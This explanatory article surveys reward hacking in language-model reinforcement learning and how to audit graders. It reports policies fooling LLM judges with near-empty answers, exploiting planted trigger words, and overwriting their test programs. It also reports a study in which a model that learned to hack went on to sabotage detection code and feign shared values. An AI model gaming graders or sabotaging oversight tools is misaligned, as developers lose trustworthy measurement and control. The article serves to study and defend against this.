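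Without an LLM judge, essays and medical answers would often go ungraded. A fallible judge may be good enough to find the weakest of several drafts, especially if the writer had no chance to adapt to the judge.

Newer judges also resist some of the known tricks. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it replies, accepted 6.0% of the near-empty answers, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. This only suggests that reasoning helps, because the two models differ in other ways and asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason made it much easier to fool. In experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them.

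## What happens to a model trained on a grader it can fool?

The error rates above mostly come from fixed sets of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the verdicts, and a faulty grader can cause anything from a slightly slower run to a model that no longer answers questions. Egashira and colleagues classify the results by tracking a second score, from a perfect grader not used in training. If this true score lags behind a clean run's score but ends up about the same, the errors only delayed training. If it levels off well below the clean run's score, training has plateaued, and if it eventually falls, training has collapsed.

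Gupta and Joshi compared the training experiments in their survey and found that the outcome depends less on how often the grader errs than on whether the policy can trigger those errors repeatedly.

### Flipped verdicts

Policies can learn even when many verdicts are wrong, if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the mathematics questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Both error rates were 40%, so *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, was 0.2. When half of the questions were reversed, *J* was zero and the model didn't learn.

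In other experiments, training was less tolerant of wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers did little damage, but flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, perhaps because individual flips affect many more groups. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without the usual limit on the size of each update. Random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

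Some of the tolerance may come from the models rather than the training method. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified habits the Qwen model already had. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The question is still open, and it affects most of the field, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

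Zhu and Kang tested a less random kind of error by replacing correct answers in the key with the model's own mistakes. Performance fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. Even the larger drop is smaller than one might expect, partly because 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were actually correct.

### One planted word

To compare random grading errors with errors that have a trigger, Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to the grader and still know the true score. Both models began at roughly 20% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

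| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

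The last two faults differ by one word, but they led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. They stopped improving because every answer already got the full reward. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training replaced the arithmetic with guessing. The collapsed Qwen model solved only 4% of the sums when given 16 tries at each, compared with 86% before training.

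Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of all answers that contain the trigger. It is negative if those answers are worse than average.

They then trained one OLMo model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Before training, each trigger appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained with it learned to repeat the prompt over and over, and its true score fell to 0.02 out of 1. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but was in only 5.9% of answers. That trigger died out during training, and the model's true score reached 0.89. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage produced plateaus whether they were common or rare.

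In another test, the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Yet the results were worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1, so a model that can already do some of the sums gains more by getting them right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower, and the Qwen model headed towards collapse before starting to recover after about 100 steps.

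In an extreme test of false negatives, the grader rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to do the sums in Chinese and OLMo to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both models then improved at arithmetic.

The results were similar with three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but they all come from a single kind of task, with faults the researchers chose.

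### Tricks that policies found by themselves

Real graders have faults that nobody planted, and policies find them. Zhao and colleagues began studying near-empty answers after a training run collapsed. The run used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which was given a reference answer for each question. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When the trained model was then given 5,000 new questions, 94.3% of its replies consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge rated about 90% of the model's replies correct, so the model would have looked excellent from its training score alone.

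Training with the same set-up can collapse in one run and not in another. Li and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary yes-or-no judge, without giving the policies any of the phrases from the researchers' search. Five of 10 runs collapsed on MATH, and 3 of 10 on grade-school arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the collapsed runs on MATH ended in empty answers, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps. If 3 runs in 10 collapse, a developer who tries three runs has about a one in three chance of seeing no collapse.

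Agents can find more elaborate tricks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent works with simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The grader checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions, and uses an LLM judge to check free text. In search tasks, the only such action is the final message to the user. When Froger and colleagues used this grader as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex strings of code. In their example, the agent was asked which contact the user had the most events with. It replied with a tangle of conditional statements and no answer, and the judge accepted the message. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

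A model can also exploit a grader that makes no mistakes about what it checks. In experiments by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, a model had to find a logical rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The grader checked only whether the model's answer gave the right labels, and the model learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. From about training step 250, the training score rose while the true score stalled.

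Hacking can return after it seems to have gone away if the model can change the grader. Wu and Tang trained models on coding tasks in which a submission could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Early hacks failed and the models stopped trying them, but later hacks succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

### Training on rubrics

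When a judge scores many criteria separately, the same answer can show both real progress and exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check, and they counted a new credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

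With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's apparent learning was not real. These figures are probably too low, because a credit counted as valid if even one of the checking models accepted it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

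The share of new credits that were wrong rose with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. If it had risen because the policy ran out of criteria it could actually meet, it should have risen with both. The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the judge's usual errors rather than found a new way to fool it. The increase was about the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

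The weak judge's mistakes also affected results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316.

A developer watching only the weak judge's score would have had no reason to stop at step 200, because that score was highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal by having the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' score peaked.

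### Faulty graders that did little harm

Unlike a planted trigger, a weak unit test may accept a wrong program without teaching the policy anything it can use elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a stricter set (about 105 per task). Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and fixed the main analysis in advance.

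During training, the original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward than the stricter tests. But on held-out tasks scored with the stricter tests, the models trained with each set differed by only 0.2 points. The 95% upper limit on the disadvantage of training with the original tests was 0.75 points. Results were similar for two other small models.

Some of the inflated reward went to programs that were wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that the original tests had accepted and the stricter ones rejected, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the other cases had a different cause, such as a stricter test that rejected correct code. But the policy didn't learn to make more of these mistakes. Wrong programs made up a steady or falling share of the rewarded programs throughout training, and that share didn't grow when Zhang extended the runs to 800 steps.

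One reason is that the wrong programs had no common trick. All 55 from the task that produced the most were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the tests were rewarding existing errors rather than a newly learned exploit. Training also reinforces correct and wrongly accepted programs in the same group equally. All the reinforcement goes to mistakes only when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

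This is good evidence that leaky tests don't always damage a model, but damage would have been hard to detect in this experiment. Training with either set of tests raised held-out pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the tasks were short.

Some models don't learn to hack even when researchers want them to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the exploitable grader and a secure one grew a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with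 bugs that the weaker tests missed. The models did learn to hack when the prompt told them to look for exploits, so they mainly lacked the tendency to try.

Khalifa and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, gave eight models a task whose tests the models could overwrite. Only two learned to overwrite them through reinforcement learning alone.

### Why the outcomes differ

A grader's error can spoil training only if the policy tries the behaviour that triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and the fault had no effect. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a policy can be too weak to exploit a judge that a stronger policy learns to fool. A grader that was safe for training one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

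The behaviour must also earn more reward than honest work. Wu and Tang found that the policy learned to hack most readily when it could earn little reward honestly. This agrees with the finding that coding agents cheat more on harder tasks, and with the fact that training strongly reinforces an answer when it is the only one in its group to pass.

A model is also more likely to learn to exploit a grader if one trick works on many questions. "Thought Process:" could earn a reward on almost any question, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the next, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless on another. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the collapsed judge experiments and Zhang's results, although they also differ in model, task and type of grader.

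Policies can take hundreds of steps to begin exploiting a grader's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that were less closely connected with doing the task well. A 200-step test could therefore miss a fault that ruins a longer run, so the absence of hacking in a short experiment is only weak evidence that a grader is safe.

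A judge's average accuracy still helps predict how good a policy trained on its verdicts will be. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark yet produced better policies.

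### Hacking passed on through training data

A model can learn to hack before it is trained with a faulty grader. Developers often start by training a model on solutions written by another model. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models this way, and 1.2% of the solutions contained hacking. Two Qwen models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

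Two of six models hacked with such examples and two of eight hacked without them, so the experiment is weak evidence that the examples make hacking more common. The difference in severity is clearer, because the models that hacked without the examples plateaued and did not collapse.

Hacking can also spread from one exploit to others. After trying reinforcement learning, EleutherAI trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 different kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

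### Misbehaviour beyond the task

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported a much wider effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that they knew could be exploited, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

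It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

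Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked nearly all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The effect therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets hacking, and not just on which code earns the reward. A model may become more likely to misbehave in other ways if it interprets hacking as cheating than if it interprets it as permitted.

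The study shows what can follow from reward hacking, but not how often it does in normal training. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks on which the hacks would work. Another limit, Zhang points out, is that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment were honest mistakes, without the cheating that seems to drive the effect. If that is right, rewarding program C, the leap-year function with a bug, should be much less dangerous than rewarding program B, which looks up the tested years, though Zhang didn't test this.

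Correcting the reward later may not undo what the model has learned. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the hacking rate fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to hack. The model would have looked fixed to anyone who checked only the hacking rate.

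## How can the final grader be audited?

A developer can check a unit test by running a larger test suite, or an LLM judge by asking people. But every project eventually accepts some verdict without checking it further, and whatever produces that verdict is the final grader. An audit can find many of the final grader's errors before a policy learns to exploit them, but it can't prove that the grader is always right.

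An audit has five steps:

1. Write down what success means, including what must stay as it was.
2. Run two controls. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail.
3. Give the grader work that the auditor knows is wrong, and count how much of it passes.
4. Search for attempts that pass without succeeding.
5. After training, measure the errors again on the trained policy's own attempts.

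The controls come early because the later results depend on them. A grader that rejects everything has no false positives, so its rejections of wrong work aren't evidence that it works until it has accepted the reference solution. The other control takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the fault that let an agent that returned empty responses score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Attacks also need a control. Wan and colleagues describe Provael, a tool that attacks robot policies and counts how often the robot enters an unsafe region. Its reports include the count without an attack, which was two runs in fifty for the one policy measured so far.

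### Editing a correct run

To test a grader, an auditor can take a correct run and change one thing to make it wrong. Abrich did this in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) for two benchmarks that test agents on everyday software. AppWorld simulates apps for payments, music and messages. WorkArena uses web forms in ServiceNow, a commercial system for office administration.

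Abrich executed each edited run from a fresh start. A separate program then read the stored data before the benchmark's own grader gave its verdict. An edited run counted as a confirmed false positive only if the separate program found the wrong effect and the grader still passed the run.

One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich edited the run to repeat the last one, so one coworker received two requests for the same debt, and the tests still passed. The tests store new requests in a table with one entry per receiver, so the duplicate shares an entry with the original, and no test counts the requests. The tests missed the duplicate in all three versions of this task, and in all three versions of another task where the edited run added a song to a queue twice.

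| Edit to the correct run | AppWorld runs graded | Confirmed false positives | WorkArena runs graded | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested work missing or wrong | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Something extra changed | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

AppWorld's tests passed 39 of the 48 runs with a repeated call, but the separate program showed that in 33 of these the repetition added nothing to the database, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. An auditor who looked only at verdicts would have reported 39 false positives instead of 6. The program counted changes without comparing values, so Abrich lists the 33 as unconfirmed, not as harmless. WorkArena's grader also passed nine runs that left out a requested field, but these were harmless because the form had already filled in the right value.

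Abrich also gave each grader runs that correctly completed the wrong task. In the hardest cases, that task differed from the right one in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient, and the graders rejected all 118.

WorkArena's grader did not catch any of the runs in which an agent filled a field outside the task, even though its developers had written a check for this. A script in the web page sets a flag when an agent changes such a field, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader reads it.

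The 36 runs cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form, with three runs each. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result, for example because the form had hidden or disabled the field. Abrich also called the grader only once, after submission, whereas WorkArena normally calls it after every step. When called after every field entry, the grader detected the extra change if the agent made it first or used a drop-down menu. It still gave full reward to all eight runs in which the agent made the extra change last, in a text field or a field linking to another record. According to Abrich, the browser reports a change to these fields only when the cursor leaves the field. If the field is filled last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the flag is then lost.

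### Checking that nothing else changed

In computer science, a correct result satisfies both a postcondition, that the requested change was made, and a frame condition, that nothing else changed. Every false positive that Abrich confirmed violated the frame condition. This is partly because Abrich devised the edits by reading the graders' code. But Abrich also cites a separate study by Sun, who altered the final data in three benchmarks and ran the official graders on it. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

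The harm done by the duplicate request is less clear. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents created a payment request in 249 runs and repeated the identical call in 29 of them. All 29 runs failed for one reason or another, so none earned an undeserved pass. However, those runs come from other tasks, some of which do have a test that counts requests.

At least three published training methods use a task set that includes the dinner requests, and all three would give the duplicate full reward. A correct run gets the same reward, so training wouldn't push a policy towards duplicates. It also wouldn't correct a policy that already sends them, for example because it retries when it can't tell whether the first request went through. Abrich trained no policy, so nobody knows how often this would happen. An audit that looks for tricks that raise the score would miss the duplicate, because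 the score stays the same.

With an added test that counts the requests or the songs, the graders rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. Abrich also tried the new tests on 13 older runs by real agents that had passed the original tests. All 13 passed again, including one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked, a side effect the new tests don't check for.

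A more general check compares all the stored data with the expected final state, as τ-bench does. The auditor then has to decide which differences don't matter, such as timestamps, and what to do when a task has several right outcomes. Asking an LLM judge to spot side effects is easier but unreliable. In a test that Abrich cites, no judge correctly identified the mistake in more than 24.1% of 232 runs with harmful side effects.

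### Fuzzing a grader

Hand-written edits cover few cases. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, uses a program to generate many unusual inputs and find those that another program mishandles. Fuzzing a grader requires knowing the right verdict on each input. The generator can ensure this by starting from a correct answer and either rewriting it without changing its meaning or changing it so that it is certainly wrong.

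Both kinds of change find errors in real graders. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin's audit of checkers for mathematical answers, which should treat equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Four configurations of widely used checkers were tested on the same set of equivalent answers, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

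Ray fuzzed pairs of graders, one deliberately faulty and one strict, and saved the attempts on which they disagreed. The faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong commands to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. Those rates depend on the faults Ray chose to build in, so they don't describe graders in use. The speed with which a blind search found an exploit is more informative. The search picked from a prepared pool of answers and received only the reward, yet it found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool commands. It never needed more than four tries.

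Fuzzing also shows which checks make a difference. Ray's loosest mathematics grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, but a stricter comparison of numbers caught them all.

In Ray's tests of existing tools, Math-Verify, a popular answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 supposedly wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, and whether that counts as wrong depends on what the task required. More tests can't settle this, so the auditor has to define success first. The other tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong commands, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. An auditor should count unreadable inputs separately, since rejecting them doesn't show that a tool can recognize a wrong command.

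### How Meta tested Gaia2's grader

Froger and colleagues used two kinds of test to check the grader for Gaia2, the phone-app benchmark in which an agent once fooled the grader with tangled code. For the first, they altered the known correct actions for each task in ways that should or should not change the verdict, then checked that it changed only when it should. These tests are quick to rerun after every change to the grader, but they catch only errors that somebody anticipated, and the altered actions may not resemble what a real agent does.

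The second test therefore used 450 hand-labelled runs by agents built on various models. Two graders judged the runs: the benchmark's own, which uses an LLM judge only for free text, and an LLM judge given all the actions and criteria at once.

| Grader | Agreement with the labels | Precision (share of accepted runs that succeeded) | Recall (share of successes accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |
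| LLM judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Precision varies with the policy's success rate, so the false-positive rate is more useful, and it can be estimated from the table. The figures are consistent only if a little under a third of the 450 runs succeeded, which leaves roughly 310 failures. The LLM judge on its own accepted about a third of those failures, while Gaia2's grader accepted one or two.

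### What a clean result can prove

A grader that rejects every wrong attempt in an audit may still accept some wrong attempts later. If its false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it rejects all 300 wrong attempts in an audit is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰, which is 22% for a rate of 0.5% and 5% for a rate of 1%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on 300 wrong attempts therefore rules out rates above about 1% but provides little evidence about lower ones.

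If the grader rejects all *n* wrong attempts in an audit, the upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 wrong attempts with no false positives. Training can easily include 100,000 failed attempts, and at a rate of 0.1% the grader would reward 100 of them. If those 100 share a trigger, they may be enough for the policy to learn it.

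The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, which would put the limit at 1.8%. But those runs come from 16 task templates with three versions each, and across both benchmarks, versions of the same template got identical verdicts in 107 of the 109 groups that Abrich could compare. Counting each template as one trial raises the limit to 17% of templates. Even this limit assumes that the templates and edits were chosen at random. Abrich didn't choose them that way, so the paper gives no overall error rate.

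Even a large sample cannot show whether the grader catches a kind of failure that the sample leaves out. Testing it on three hundred programs that crash, for example, would not show whether it catches programs that look up the tested inputs. The audit therefore also needs a deliberate search for ways to fool the grader, and the report should state who attacked, with how many tries and with what knowledge. In the SWE-bench audits, a stronger attacker more than doubled the share of tasks found to be hackable.

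### Correcting a pass rate

An auditor who knows the error rates can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. With *s*, *t* and *f* again as the true success rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, the share of attempts that pass is

observed = *s*·*t* + (1 − *s*)·*f*.

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (observed − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a policy's attempts overall, and that it accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. The true success rate is then (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 67%.

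The accuracy of the corrected success rate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the 20% comes from 100 wrong attempts, its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, and the corrected success rate could be anything from 62% to 69%. The formula divides by the index *J*, so all uncertainty grows as *J* shrinks. The formula can also give an impossible result. Here, a pass rate of 15% would imply a negative success rate, which means the error rates don't apply to these attempts.

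Training is the most likely reason for that, because it changes the attempts. If the policy learns to produce failures that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate rises to 50%, the same 70% corresponds to a true success rate of (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 44%.

Correcting a pass rate with outdated error rates can be worse than not correcting it at all. Suppose the policy's raw pass rate was 40% before training, which corrects to 27%, and has since risen by 30 points. Correcting with the old error rates gives a gain of 40 points, from 27% to 67%, but the real gain is 18 points.

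### Measuring again after training

To update the error rates, someone has to label attempts by the trained policy. Wan and colleagues recommend labelling attempts from the first and last versions of the policy in the same way, so that any rise in errors comes from training, not from a change in how attempts were labelled.

The auditor should sample accepted and rejected attempts separately. In the example with a 70% pass rate and a true success rate of 44%, checking 100 attempts of each kind would find about 60 real successes among the accepted ones and about 7 among the rejected ones. The estimated success rate is then 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.07, which is 44%, give or take 7 points. This calculation doesn't need the old error rates. Checking the accepted attempts also shows what kinds of failure the grader passes.

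People can't label samples from every stage of a long run, so a panel of held-out graders can do part of the work. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of the policy with both the training grader and the panel, and reporting

panel ratio = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training grader.

If the training grader's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the panel's from 0.38 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4, so the panel confirms 40% of the gain. A ratio of zero means the panel confirms none of the gain, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse by the panel's standard while its reward rose. Both gains should appear next to the ratio, because dividing by a very small gain makes the result meaningless.

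A low ratio can occur without reward hacking, because random errors shrink a measured gain by the factor *J*. A panel with a *J* of 0.8 confirms only 80% of a real gain, even when the training grader is perfect. A more dangerous error occurs when the panel and the training grader have the same weakness, because the panel then confirms a gain that isn't real. Nine LLM judges provided only about two independent votes in Kohli's experiment, so a panel of LLM judges can easily share a blind spot.

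Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different companies to track training on medical and science rubrics, and compared the judges with human graders. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight. People agree with each other about as well on similar tasks, so the panel is a reasonable reference, though far from perfect. It also stops being held out if developers keep choosing the version of the policy that the panel scores highest, because they are then selecting for the panel's errors too.

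### What a report on a grader should contain

Few papers report enough for others to judge their grader. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what to include, as do Wan and colleagues, and Abrich's paper is a good example of reporting runs that didn't work. The table combines the most useful items.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The grader's version and settings | Two configurations of one mathematics checker disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers |
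| False positives and false negatives separately, with the number of attempts behind each | One agreement figure hides which error is common and how certain the figure is |
| Where the graded attempts came from | One robot grader's accuracy differed by eight points between real videos and videos made by a learned simulator |
| How often two people gave the same label | Otherwise nobody can tell the grader's errors from the labellers' |
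| Error rates at the start and end of training | Training changes the attempts |
| Results of a deliberate search for exploits | Ordinary attempts may never contain the trigger |
| Audit runs that failed or gave no result | Abrich planned 84 comparisons on WorkArena and could use 36 |

Abrich also chose the edits and the rules for classifying results before each experiment, and lists three decisions made after seeing results. Setting the rules in advance matters because an auditor who can redefine an error afterwards can make almost any grader look good or bad.

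### Human labels have errors too

Most audits end with a person's judgment, and Wan and colleagues note that papers rarely report how often such judgments are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong.

Even rare mistakes in the labels can distort an audit. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a person mislabels 2% of both successes and failures, and the grader makes no mistakes. The person labels 212 attempts successful, 16 of which are really failures. The grader correctly rejects those 16, so its measured false-negative rate is 7.5% even though it is perfect. Having two people label each attempt exposes some of these mistakes, but not those that both people make, for example because a hand hides the object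 from the camera.

The auditor's software can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the WorkArena audit, Abrich's program accidentally overwrote the serial number the grader expected. This invalidated 9 of the 21 false positives Abrich had counted as confirmed. None of the automatic checks detected the error, and Abrich found it later by reading the code. The published audit uses a corrected program and new runs.

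### Measuring the world directly

A physical measurement removes some of these problems. A sensor on a drawer gives its position in millimetres, and no phrase or camera angle can change the reading. People still have to choose what to measure and where to set the limit. In the drawer experiments, the simulator's measurements were exact, but an attempt that opened both drawers still counted as a success because the definition of success mentioned only one drawer. Wan and colleagues report the same gap in robot benchmarks that check safety separately from success, where policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

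Measurements on real robots are also slow. SureSim, a method in the survey by Wan and colleagues, runs a small number of trials both on a real robot and in a simulator, then shifts the success rate from a larger set of simulated trials by the average difference. If a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials but does 10 percentage points worse on the real robot in the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 70%. As with a grader's error rates, the difference has to be measured again after the policy changes.

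### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the strictest graders. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof.

In November 2026, Lean made it possible to check a proof that nobody could have read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. Apart from a known set of exceptions, it places all of them on a single line. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct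 the next day, after confirming four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement and not a similar one.
4. Independent checkers accept the proof.

Only the last of these is about the logic of the proof. The others close gaps much like those in the harness of a coding benchmark. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so whoever wrote the proof had no influence on what counted as success. To make sure the code proved this statement, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.

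Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks on the day of the release. His page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compile and that their copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte. Otherwise, a proof could pass by changing Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. He also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (statements accepted without proof), which rules out a proof that adds the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom.

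### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that for years very few serious ones had turned up in Lean's kernel. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, and people found several in a short time, both in the kernel and in other checkers. Some feared that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI system try this without being told to.

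One defence is to use many checkers. Lean's developers now maintain a collection of 36, written by different people in several programming languages. Requiring several of them to accept a proof is much stronger than a vote among LLM judges, because an invalid proof would have to trigger a bug in every one. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Some program still has to check con-leche's correctness proof, and people have to agree on what correctness means for a checker. But each added checker makes an undetected error less likely, and nobody has to rely on just one program.

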